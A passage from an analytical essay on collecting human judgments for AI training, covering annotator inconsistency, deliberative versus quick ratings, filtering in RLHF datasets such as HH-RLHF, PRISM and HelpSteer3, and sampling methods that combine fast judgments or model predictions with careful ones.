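Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that developers could handle inconsistency with a better statistical model of noise, such as one that estimates each annotator's reliability. They reply that an answer with no opinion behind it and an answer that depends on the wording need different treatment, and that the errors seem to lean towards leniency. The point about leniency is weak for the reasons above. But a better noise model would also need data about when people contradict themselves, so developers would still need repeated items.

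Another objection is that the inconsistent people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and content of the prompt. Inattention is therefore an incomplete explanation, though people can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting.

Only random errors average out over many answers, so averaging alone doesn't support the possible objection that current methods work well enough. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the complaint that testing is too expensive by arguing that even a small set of repeats is informative. They also think human preferences will still matter for safety training and personalisation even if developers rely more on automatic checks. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in practice, or whether filtering improves the resulting reward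 models.

Their list of opposing views omits the most important worry for deliberative judgments, that filtering removes thoughtful ambivalence. Someone who sees strong reasons on both sides may answer differently on different days because she understands the question well. They do concede in an appendix that filtering "may discard valid signal along with noise". In the one PRISM case they classify as genuine, a person gave 63 and then 85 to a chatbot that had agreed with a political statement about insurrection. They attribute the difference to ambivalence and suggest that such views may settle with deliberation. If so, a designer who removes inconsistent people early will lose some of those whom extra time would have helped most.

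It seems safer to keep unstable answers in the dataset, label them as unstable and let users decide whether to exclude them. The exception is answers that someone clicking at random could have produced. The designer should identify these using clear cases, not difficult moral ones.

### Asking again after people have acted

People also revise judgments because they learn how things turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen, et al., 2026) proposes collecting ratings of chatbot answers immediately and again after the user has had a chance to act on them. The paper's browser extension asks for a first rating after a conversation about something like travel or shopping. When a related email arrives, such as a hotel booking, it asks whether the user would now rate the conversation differently. It also lets the user share her browsing history from between the two ratings, which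 can help explain why she changed her mind.

In a two-week trial, the extension recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Participants changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it in 32 of those cases. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised the accuracy rating for an answer about a school project after consulting several papers.

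The examples are more informative than the statistics. The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested five kinds of rating. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would still look this significant about one time in five. Nobody gave a second rating without a related email, so the trial can't separate the effect of experience from ordinary retest noise. A larger study could ask some people for a second rating at a random time. It should also avoid asking whether they would answer "differently", since this invites them to find something to change.

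### When to keep disagreement

Disagreement between judges can come from errors, different readings of the question, different information or different values. In an invented case, five judges choose which of two patients receives a kidney. Patient A has waited seven years, has no children and used to drink heavily. Patient B has waited one year and has two children. According to the file, they have the same chance of rejecting the kidney.

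| Judge | First choice | Reason | What the designer does | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A has waited longest | Keeps the answer | A |
| Ben | B | B's children need a parent | Keeps the answer | B |
| Carol | B | Writes that A should get the kidney, but clicked B | Asks her to confirm her choice | A |
| David | B | Thought the question was who would live longer | Clarifies the question and asks again | B, because of the children |
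| Emma | B | Believes A is likelier to reject the kidney | Shows her the figures in the file | A |

The first vote was 4–1 for patient B, and the final vote was 3–2 for patient A. Carol had made an error, David had answered a different question, and Emma had lacked a fact that the others had. Keeping those disagreements would have misrepresented what the judges think. Ana and Ben understand the question and know the same facts, but Ana cares more about waiting time and Ben cares more about the children. More research won't settle their disagreement, so the designer should record both views.

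The designer has to check Ana's answer as carefully as the others. If the designer questions only the judges whose answers surprise her, she will move the group towards her own opinion. She should also keep the first answers, since her diagnosis may be wrong. Emma might read the figures, still choose B and say that a former drinker deserves the kidney less, which would mean that her disagreement had been about values all along.

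Nobody can interview every judge about thousands of questions, but repeated items make it possible to estimate how much disagreement is noise. Let w be how often a person contradicts herself when a question is repeated, and D how often two people disagree. If everyone makes random slips at the same rate, the share of questions on which their settled views differ is

d = (D − w) / (1 − 2w).

If people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions and two people disagree on 30% of questions, their settled views differ on about 19%, so more than a third of the apparent disagreement is noise. The designer should estimate real disagreement separately for easy and hard questions, because people contradict themselves more on hard ones. If people remember and repeat their earlier answers, the measured rate of self-contradiction, w, will be too low and the estimate of real disagreement too high.

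Li and colleagues can't make this calculation for PluriHarms, because each person rated each prompt once. They argue that the disagreement is systematic, and several personal traits did predict ratings. For example, people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful. But the traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the prompts, so traits could not have explained much. Without repeat ratings, we don't know how much of the remaining disagreement would persist a week later.

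### What to repeat, reword and store

A dataset of judgments about value or taste therefore needs four things that an answer key would make less important.

- **Repeated items.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items in between. That gap is too short for deliberative judgments, because someone who spent an hour on a case will remember it. The designer should wait weeks and ask whether the judge recognises the question. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate: a person whose true stability is 85% could easily score anywhere from 70% to 100%.
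- **Varied wordings.** Several people should check that two versions really mean the same thing. Most judges need to see only one version, chosen at random, while a few see both in different sessions. The designer should also randomise the order of the options and record which version each judge saw.
- **An option to withhold judgment.** Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say "don't know", and they recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" without a penalty. Separate options for "I have no view", "I am torn" and "I don't understand the question" would be better still, since only the second indicates ambivalence. Some people will use these options to skip work, so the designer should ask for a sentence of explanation.
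- **Individual answers, unaggregated.** If five people all rate a request 50, the average is the same as if two rate it 0, one rates it 50 and two rate it 100. The first group agrees that the request is borderline, and the second is deeply divided. The dataset should store every answer with an anonymous label for the judge, the date, the reason given and any later revision.

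## Why existing datasets lack these properties

AI developers collected the best-known datasets of human judgments to train chatbots, and the designs suit that purpose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic made HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In another part of the project, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. In total, they made about 160,000 comparisons. Researchers still use the dataset, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark.

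*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, is about how people differ. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to chatbots about subjects of their choice, often controversial ones. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a newer NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 items, each a conversation with two possible responses. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

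The table compares these datasets with the 2018 project and with collections of film reviews, referees' scores and court verdicts, which Evans and colleagues considered before deciding to collect their own data. "Not reported" means that the dataset's documentation doesn't give the information.

| Property | HH-RLHF | PRISM | HelpSteer3-Preference | Reviews and verdicts | 2018 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
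| Fast and deliberative judgments by the same person | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Time | Not reported | Average for the whole session | Not reported | Not reported | Limit for each answer |
| Sources and tools | Some workers told to check facts; use not reported | Not reported | Search allowed, AI tools banned; use not reported | Not reported | Search allowed for political statements; use not reported |
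| Evidence of skill | Platform qualification, checks of writing | Personal background, no test | Degree, work experience or fluency for the specialist parts | Varies | Accuracy, but on a median of five questions |
| Confidence | Strength of preference only | Rating of quality only | Strength of preference only | Varies | Probability |
| Same question again later | Not reported | Not planned | Not reported | Varies | No |
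| Individual answers released | One label per pair | Yes, with a pseudonymous ID | Outlying answers removed | Varies | Yes |

Strength of preference differs from confidence. An annotator can be certain that one response is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better.

Some of the judgments in HelpSteer3 were probably deliberative. An average item has about 6,000 characters of conversation and responses, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. Under the guidelines, annotators also had to rate each response on five scales, justify each helpfulness score in at least 50 words and explain their preference. But the dataset doesn't record how long they took, so its users can't tell which annotators spent twenty minutes and which skimmed.

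### Reviews and verdicts

Evans and colleagues found that existing collections of judgments by referees and juries did not include fast judgments from the same people or record the time and resources behind the slow ones. These collections might otherwise be a cheap source of deliberative data, because referees and juries often take hours and somebody else already pays for their work.

Both gaps are understandable, because an editor who needs a decision about a paper doesn't need to know what the referee thought after 30 seconds. They are hard to fill afterwards. A referee who has read the paper can't recover her first impression, and her memory of how long she took is a poor substitute for a log. A researcher could ask new people for fast judgments of the same papers, but the comparison would mix the effect of time with differences between people.

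An organisation that wants to use old reviews therefore has to change how it collects new ones. A journal could ask referees for a provisional score after they read the abstract and record how long they take to give a final score. This might be unwise without a trial, since the provisional score can anchor the final one.

### The cost of each label

PRISM's 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £15,750 in total. They gave 68,371 ratings, so each rating cost about 23p in pay and took about a minute and a half, including the time for the survey and for writing to the chatbots. At the same wage, a five-hour judgment would cost £45, as much as nearly 200 of those ratings.

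Designers often respond by making the material quicker to judge. Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to reduce fatigue and partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. Users of a dataset can also remove the samples that take longest to read. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* drops every HH-RLHF sample of more than 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words.

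Bai and colleagues chose quick judgments because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to collect but hard to write down as rules. They therefore wanted tasks that were as intuitive and familiar as possible, and checking the sources of a lecture does not fit that description well.

Recruiting people for long tasks is also harder. Kazama and colleagues split their 60 questions about cause and effect into five jobs because crowdworkers often refuse work above a certain length. Each question only required looking at a scatterplot, so a single question that takes an hour would presumably deter more people.

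Cost can be an obstacle even when an organisation mainly wants to measure human time. METR, a research group, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it disclosed that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, while the other 26 relied on estimates. Each attempt at such a task takes a skilled person at least a working day, and a reliable average needs several.

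### Pay that rewards speed

In its project, Anthropic unintentionally compared two ways to pay workers. About 30 regular workers received the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid by the task, and the rest from Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week.

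Bai and colleagues say that payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations, and that very high-quality interactions were easier to get on platforms like Upwork. But the Mechanical Turk workers also accepted more work, and they may have differed in other ways. Without recorded times, we can't tell how much of the difference in quality came from haste.

Paying workers by the task affects whose judgments fill the dataset. If one worker takes a minute per comparison and another takes five, and both work a full day, the faster worker supplies five times as many labels. A reward model trained with equal weight on every label will then mostly reflect the judgments of people who work fast.

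When workers pointed out that a new version of the model responded more slowly, Anthropic's researchers raised the pay rate to compensate. But a worker who chose to spend ten minutes checking a claim would presumably have earned nothing extra.

Hourly pay has the opposite problem, since it also rewards people who dawdle. Minimum times do little to prevent rushing. Shi and colleagues, who tested an interface that splits chatbot answers into claims, paid a flat £6 for a session of about half an hour and excluded anyone who took less than ten seconds per response. This removes people who click without reading, but not those who skim for eleven seconds. A designer who wants careful work could pay by the hour up to a limit and check a random sample of the sources annotators cite.

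### Agreement as the measure of quality

Without an answer key, the easiest way to judge annotators is to see whether they agree with each other. Anthropic tried this by having crowdworkers review one another's conversations and choose between the same responses, but later gave it up. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two responses to a sophisticated question. Selecting workers with high scores would therefore have favoured easy conversations.

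Bai and colleagues instead chose workers for the quality and variety of their writing, guessing that people who write well also judge well. They call the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers poor, and it gives little support to that guess.

HelpSteer3 relied much more on agreement. For each item, it kept the three ratings closest to each other and removed the rest as outliers. It then dropped items where those three differed by more than two points, on the grounds that such items were too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. For the remaining items, the final label is the rounded average of the three ratings.

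Suppose five annotators rate an item 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3. The procedure keeps 3, 2 and 2, and the label becomes 2, meaning that the second response is better. The label doesn't reflect the views of the two people who strongly preferred the first response. They may have been careless, or they may have been the only ones who looked up a citation and found it was false.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the finished dataset. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and the weighted version penalises larger differences more. They credit the high value to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering.

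The filtering could produce such a value even if the annotators rated at random. Suppose five people each choose one of the six possible ratings at random. At least three of them must favour the same response, and ratings that favour the same response never differ by more than two points. The procedure therefore keeps every item, and the weighted kappa of the three closest ratings is about 0.88. With three random raters per item, it would discard 72% of the items and the rest would have a kappa of 0.83.

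HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.89 is very weak evidence that its annotators were reliable, because it was computed after this filtering. The kappa before filtering and the share of items discarded would both be much more informative. The annotators were clearly not answering at random, since reward models trained on their answers did well on independent tests.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that developers who filter out high-disagreement items exclude genuinely complex cases. An extra hour of deliberation would often be most useful on these questions. As with unstable answers, labeling outlying ratings is safer than removing them.

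### Training methods that need only a choice

Developers have had little reason to record more than a choice, because the usual training method needs nothing else. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million binary comparisons for its reward models. Anthropic's interface let workers show how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences, and treated the rest as equal.

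This is starting to change. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models with a version of the Bradley-Terry method that gives strong preferences more weight, which had worked better than the ordinary version in their earlier research. But they left out items with an average rating of zero, so the models never learned from cases in which people found two responses equally good.

Kirk and colleagues give a good reason to collect more detail than current methods use: a researcher can turn ratings into rankings later but can't recover ratings from rankings. Time and confidence also can't be recovered later if nobody records them. Logging the minutes spent on each answer takes almost no effort, and a future training method could use the log to give careful answers more weight. However, rating scales take more thought than a simple choice, and they add some noise because one person's 70 may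 be another's 50.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Recording what annotators know and how they work means collecting private information about them. Anthropic surveyed its workers about their age, education and other characteristics, but kept the survey anonymous and separate from identifying information. This protects the workers, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether, for example, people with a graduate degree chose differently.

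PRISM shows that a dataset can link answers to people without naming them. Every rating comes with a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. Participants gave informed consent, could decline to answer demographic questions and were warned not to include their names or addresses. An acquaintance might still recognise someone from a profile that gives their religion, job status and country. Search logs would reveal even more, so a designer may have to release them only to researchers who agree to conditions.

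Commercial secrecy is harder to work around. Outsiders can read summary statistics about Meta's million comparisons, but they can't inspect the comparisons themselves. In the instructions for its adversarial task, Anthropic told workers that the project was confidential and not to share any details. Companies may therefore have much better records than any public dataset, including times and individual error rates, but outsiders can't confirm this.

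Outsourcing annotation can make differences in ratings hard to explain. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed HelpSteer3's annotators. Most ratings from Scale AI's annotators clustered around "better", while Translated's annotators more often gave hedged ratings near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's items may have been easier, with smaller differences between the responses. If both groups had rated some of the same items, it would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

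### The supply of experts

Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models. HelpSteer3 also used specialists, requiring a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for programming questions, and fluency for questions in other languages. More than 6,400 people took part.

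That is an impressive number of people, but the three ratings kept for each item total about 121,000, or only 19 per person. A few dozen shared questions are enough to identify clearly weak annotators, but 19 ratings of mostly different items show very little about one person's skill. The paper doesn't report what the specialists earned. Scale AI set their pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living.

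The benefit of stricter entry requirements is uncertain. A reward model trained only on the science items scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers correct responses to incorrect ones. A model trained only on the general items scored 77.1%, although it had almost four times as many items. On JudgeBench, the general model scored slightly higher, with 69.7% against 68.9%. Each specialist label may therefore be more useful, but the two groups judged different questions, which could also explain the result.

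A reward model trained only on the programming items scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming problems, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because they had asked their engineers to consider comments and coding style as well, while JudgeBench counts only whether a program works. Qualified judges can give sensible answers to a different question from the one a later user cares about. Designers can avoid this with little extra effort by asking for separate verdicts on correctness and style.

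### When quick labels are good enough

Present practice has a reasonable defence. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data from many people would be about as useful as a smaller, intensively checked dataset, and some of their results support this. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their reward model picked the better response 86% of the time, while another group had reported an average human score of 75%.

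Their largest reward model also agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. We would expect this if the workers made many random mistakes that cancelled out in training. The comparison used only about 320 items, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is some evidence that a model can be more reliable than the individual labels it was trained on.

Ghafouri and colleagues also think quick comparisons work reasonably well if annotators understand the criterion in the same way, already have stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many tasks with clear differences in quality plausibly meet these conditions. For example, annotators don't need an hour of research to choose between a response that answers the question and one that rambles.

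Several participants in Shi and colleagues' study said they preferred the plain side-by-side view for simple questions, because the list of separate claims distracted them, but liked the list better for complicated ones. These preferences don't measure accuracy, but they fit the idea that a designer should save the more demanding procedure for hard questions.

Taking the majority answer from many quick judges fails when most of them make the same mistake, and collecting more labels then makes the wrong answer look more certain. If each of five independent judges has a 40% chance of being right about a question, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right only about 2% of the time.

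On the separate set of comparisons where it scored 86%, the reward model made a mistake that quick judges could easily share. Anthropic researchers wrote two responses to a question about how American presidential elections work. One said that it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other gave a confident explanation with false numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model strongly preferred the false one. In its other confident mistakes on that test, it also preferred a thorough but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

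People wrote those responses, and the reward model was trained only on text written by AI models, so it may have failed partly because the material was unfamiliar. But Bai and colleagues had not expected their workers to do much fact-checking. They note that workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though the detailed instructions for regular workers asked them to check specific claims and warned about invented links.

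The newer data have not removed the bias toward longer, formatted responses. On RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues' English reward model chose a short correct response over a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% when the incorrect response was longer, and to 54.9% when that response also had headings, lists or bold text. The accuracy of a model trained on the items in other languages fell only from 84.7% to 76.7%. The gap between the two models shows that the data can reduce this bias, but it doesn't show whether having annotators read more slowly would.

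Clear differences in quality are probably also less common than they were in 2022. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate when both responses in a pair scored highly. They give several possible reasons, including that good responses are harder to tell apart. As chatbots improve, more comparisons will be between two fluent, plausible responses, and an annotator may have to check facts to find the better one.

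### What recent expert datasets now record

Some recent datasets already meet several of the requirements. JudgmentBench and GPQA report their judges' qualifications and how long they typically took, and PERSONAJUDGE adds click logs and spoken explanations.

It is therefore no longer rare for datasets to document annotators' expertise and time, but designers mostly publish averages. A median of two minutes per legal comparison is useful, but it doesn't identify a lawyer who took half an hour. Evidence on whether judgments are stable is harder to find. When JudgmentBench's lawyers repeated comparisons, the answers had been rewritten, so the results don't show whether a lawyer would make the same choice twice when given the same answers.

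## What a fixed budget can buy: combining fast and deliberative judgments

A designer with $10,000 who pays $100 per deliberative judgment can buy only 100 judgments, and $100 buys little of an expert's time. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they recruited the lawyers, so $100 would pay for 48 minutes or 6 minutes.

A researcher with a fixed budget can get a better estimate by collecting fast judgments on many questions and deliberative judgments on a small random sample of them. The sample shows how the two kinds of judgment are related, and she can use that relation to estimate the deliberative judgments for the full set of questions. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, and Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory for surveys in 1938.

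### From quick ratings to a deliberative average

Suppose the designer wants to know the average rating people would give the lectures on a large website if they checked the sources. She collects quick ratings of 2,000 lectures, then picks 80 of those lectures at random and pays the same people to check the sources and rate them again. The quick ratings average 62 out of 100 for all 2,000 lectures and 66 for the 80. The deliberative ratings of the 80 average 55.

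The quick ratings of the 80 lectures happen to be four points higher than usual. If each additional point of quick rating goes with 0.8 points of deliberative rating, the designer should lower her estimate of 55 by 0.8 × 4, to 51.8. The quick viewers' ratings were 11 points too high, but this doesn't affect her estimate, because she uses them only to check whether her 80 lectures are typical.

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its typical error, is

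s²[(1 − r²)/n + r²/N],

where s² is the variance of deliberative judgments, r is the correlation between the two kinds, n is the number of pairs and N is the number of fast judgments, including those in pairs. The first term comes from whatever the quick ratings fail to predict, so only more pairs can reduce it. (Estimating the 0.8 from 80 pairs adds about 1%, which the formula ignores.)

The table shows what $10,000 buys if a fast judgment costs $1.

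| Deliberative judgments | Fast judgments | Variance if r = 0.7 | Variance if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.0100 s² | 0.0100 s² |
| 97 | 300 | 0.0069 s² | 0.0097 s² |
| 91 | 900 | 0.0061 s² | 0.0101 s² |
| 80 | 2,000 | 0.0066 s² | 0.0114 s² |

At a correlation of 0.7, the mix of 80 deliberative and 2,000 fast judgments is as precise as 151 deliberative judgments alone, which would cost $15,100. At 0.3, it is less precise than spending the whole budget on deliberative judgments, because the fast judgments add too little precision to make up for the 20 deliberative ones the designer gave up. The mix is more precise only if the correlation is above about 0.46, so she needs to measure it in a pilot study first.

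A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the correlation, r, between fast and deliberative judgments. Twenty pairs cost $2,020, and if their correlation is 0.7, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.87. The safer choice then is 91 deliberative judgments and 900 fast ones, which is close to the best split if r is 0.7 and loses almost nothing if r is 0.3. If fast judgments cost $10 instead of $1, no split helps unless r is above about 0.57.

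The fast and deliberative judgments can come from different people. This would probably lower the correlation, but it would avoid the anchoring that Bago and colleagues found when people answered twice.

### Why the pairs have to be a random sample

Using deliberative judgments only on doubtful cases misses the errors among the cases that quick readers passed. Suppose quick readers have passed 800 of 1,000 claims as true and marked the other 200 as doubtful. An hour's research on each claim would show that 5% of the passed claims and half of the doubtful ones are false, for a total of 140 false claims, or 14%. Researching only the doubtful claims would find 100 of these and miss the other 40.

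A designer who researches 100 of the doubtful claims will find about 50 false ones. If she treats these claims as typical, she will conclude that half of all claims are false. If she assumes the readers were right about every claim they passed, she will conclude that 10% are false. She can't discover either mistake from her data, because she never researched a claim the readers had passed.

She can still favour doubtful claims as long as she picks at random within each group and corrects for the different chances of selection. If she researches 60 of the 200 doubtful claims and 40 of the 800 passed claims, each doubtful claim she researches represents about 3.33 claims and each passed claim represents 20. She should expect to find 30 false claims in the first group and two in the second, which gives an estimate of 30 × 3.33 + 2 × 20 = 140 false claims in total.

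Even this includes too many doubtful claims if the aim is to estimate the overall rate. The most precise design divides the work in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. Here that means researching about 64 passed claims and 36 doubtful ones. Passed claims get the larger share because there are four times as many of them, even though their verdicts vary less.

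*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) shows how much a reviewer can miss by skipping cases that seem settled. An automated judge decided whether predictions about future research matched papers that later appeared. Eight annotators then labelled 340 pairs of predictions and papers, including some that the judge had rejected. They confirmed 46% of the matches it had accepted. Labels on rejected pairs were needed to estimate how many real matches the judge had missed. After weighting for how the pairs were selected, the researchers estimated that it had found only about 4% of all real matches (95% interval 3% to 7%). Both percentages are uncertain because the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

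### Replacing the fast judgments with a model's predictions

The same arithmetic works with an AI model's predictions in place of fast judgments, an approach statisticians call prediction-powered inference. The model predicts the human judgment for every question, people judge a random sample of the questions, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error on that sample from its average prediction across all questions. A tuned version also adjusts how much weight the predictions get, and its variance is given by the formula above, with model predictions replacing fast judgments.

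Because predictions cost almost nothing, N can be large enough to make the second term negligible. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that the number of human verdicts needed then falls by a fraction of about r². Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and a model agrees with careful human verdicts 85% of the time on true and false claims alike. Its correlation with those verdicts, r, is then 0.7, so the researcher needs about half as many of them. At 65% agreement, r is 0.3, and she needs only about 9% fewer.

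Using a model's predictions without human judgments is much riskier than combining the two. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using scores from a language model. With the scores alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. Combining the scores with human ratings brought that figure close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone.

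*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler way to use the predictions. The researchers took datasets with complete human labels, hid the labels and revealed only those each method would have bought. One test used 2,017 comparisons from HelpSteer3, with a budget of 504 labels. A language model scored every comparison, and the researchers sorted the comparisons within each task type into ten bins by score. They then sampled comparisons at random from each bin, in proportion to its size, and averaged their human labels.

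Sorting the comparisons into bins by score reduced the mean squared error by 38% compared with sampling at random within each type of task. Matching that result without the bins would have taken about 700 labels. The reduction was only 7% to 14% on Chatbot Arena, another set of human preferences. Once the comparisons were in bins, correcting the average with the model's scores reduced the error by at most another 5%, even with the best possible weights. Sorting and sampling therefore seems the better place for a small team to start, and it doesn't require a pilot.

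The HelpSteer3 result may be too favourable, because the labels kept after filtering that dataset are probably easier for a model to predict. Gains can also be tiny when models predict people's judgments poorly. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the model's preferences correlated only weakly with human preferences, and the tuned version of prediction-powered inference was only marginally more accurate than using the human labels alone.

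### Estimating an average and predicting a single judgment

Combining fast and deliberative judgments can give a precise average even when predictions for individual items are imprecise. Suppose deliberative ratings of lectures have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.7 with fast ones. Then 80 deliberative and 2,000 fast judgments give the average deliberative rating to within about 1.6 points. But a prediction of one lecture's deliberative rating from its fast rating will typically miss by 14 points, and collecting more fast judgments won't reduce that error.

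Evans and colleagues wanted fast judgments for this harder purpose, and argued that a fixed budget might achieve more if spent on a mix of fast and slow judgments than on slow ones alone. But their best algorithm relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it could not help with new questions.

To handle new questions, a model has to learn from the content of questions. Fast judgments can help it learn which features people notice, but if it trains only on fast judgments, adding more will only make it better at predicting fast judgments. One remedy is to train the model on fast judgments first and then tune it on deliberative ones, much as the Google team tuned its retina algorithm on adjudicated labels.

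The sampling rules are also different. The designer can choose the training questions that seem most informative, but the test questions have to be a random sample, and none of them should appear in the training data with anyone's answer attached. The 2018 test set did not meet the last condition.

Success on one kind of question is also weak evidence of success on another. *Validating language models as study participants* makes this point about language models that stand in for people in experiments, and recommends correcting the models' answers with a small sample that both people and the model have answered. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the same idea to social science, treating human answers as the gold standard and a model's answers as possibly informative additions. This corrects an average for the model's errors, but it can't identify which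 individual predictions are wrong.

### Can language models predict what a particular person thinks?

If a language model could predict Alice's deliberative judgments from what she has said before, a designer would need to collect far fewer of them from her. Early results looked promising. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) describes models of 1,052 people, built from interviews about their lives. The models reproduced participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

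As a baseline, a model given only people's demographic details reached 74% on the same measure, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). Most people share many opinions, so a model can do fairly well by guessing what a typical person would say.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) tested how much personal information improves a model's predictions of a person's answers. They built models of individuals from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and compared the models' answers with the people's on 164 measures. In the table, accuracy is one minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well a model predicts which people will give higher answers than others.

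| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The long questionnaire took people almost two and a half hours, but it made the models hardly more accurate than demographic facts did. The correlation improved more, but by the rule of thumb a correlation of 0.20 would save only about 4% of the human answers. Peng and colleagues calculate that the models estimated averages about as accurately as asking ten people would. Asking ten people is cheap in most surveys, but it is expensive when they are experts who each spend five hours on a question.

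Other recent studies also suggest that models rely heavily on what people are like in general. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) predicted personality questionnaire results from people's writing and found that models often made predictions close to the population average, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

A person's past judgments on the same task may be more useful than her life story. In the PERSONAJUDGE study, He and colleagues found that giving a model up to eight examples of an annotator's past choices, sometimes with her spoken reasons, improved its accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over giving it none. The models did worse on annotators whose choices differed more from the consensus. An individual model would be most useful for these annotators, since the majority's answer already predicts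 everyone else's choices fairly well.

The models in the PERSONAJUDGE study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind today's, so current systems may do better. But these studies used surveys, short experiments and comparisons that took about a minute, so they don't show whether a model can predict what someone would conclude after a day of research. Such predictions might even be easier on factual questions, where a strong model can work out the answer that careful people tend to reach. There is less reason for optimism on questions of value.

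### When fast judgments fail on the cases that matter

Fast judgments can correlate well with deliberative ones across a whole sample even if they are badly wrong on a small and important part of it. Suppose 95% of lectures are ordinary. Their deliberative ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and quick ratings differ from them only by random errors of about 10 points. The other 5% are polished but false, and quick viewers rate them 80 while careful viewers rate them 20. The overall correlation is still 0.72, so a designer who saw only that number would think her fast judgments were good.

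This is not a serious problem for estimating the average rating. A random sample of 80 pairs will contain about four of the false lectures, and their low deliberative ratings will lower the estimate by roughly the right amount. But if only 1% of lectures were like this, a sample of 80 would include none of them 45% of the time.

A recommender system, by contrast, shows people the lectures with the highest predicted ratings. If the ordinary ratings follow a bell curve, false lectures make up about 22% of those that quick viewers rate 80 or higher. A system trained on the quick ratings would recommend false lectures far more often than a random choice would. If lecturers learned which lectures the system favors, they would produce more false ones, and the correlation from the original pilot would no longer apply.

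Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They gave fewer human checks to answers whose automatic scores made them look clear-cut. This helped with 13 of 19 question-answering systems and halved the error for one, but for another system the error rose by 72%. That system's highest-scoring answers had looked almost certain to be right, so the method cut their human checks from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of them.

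The objection therefore holds for training and for any decision that depends on the top of a ranking, but it is much weaker for averages. The designer should reserve some deliberative judgments for questions whose fast judgments are confident or very favourable, choose those questions at random within that group, and report the group's results separately. If she trains a system on the data, she also needs new pairs drawn from what the system recommends.

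### More people, questions, time or repeats

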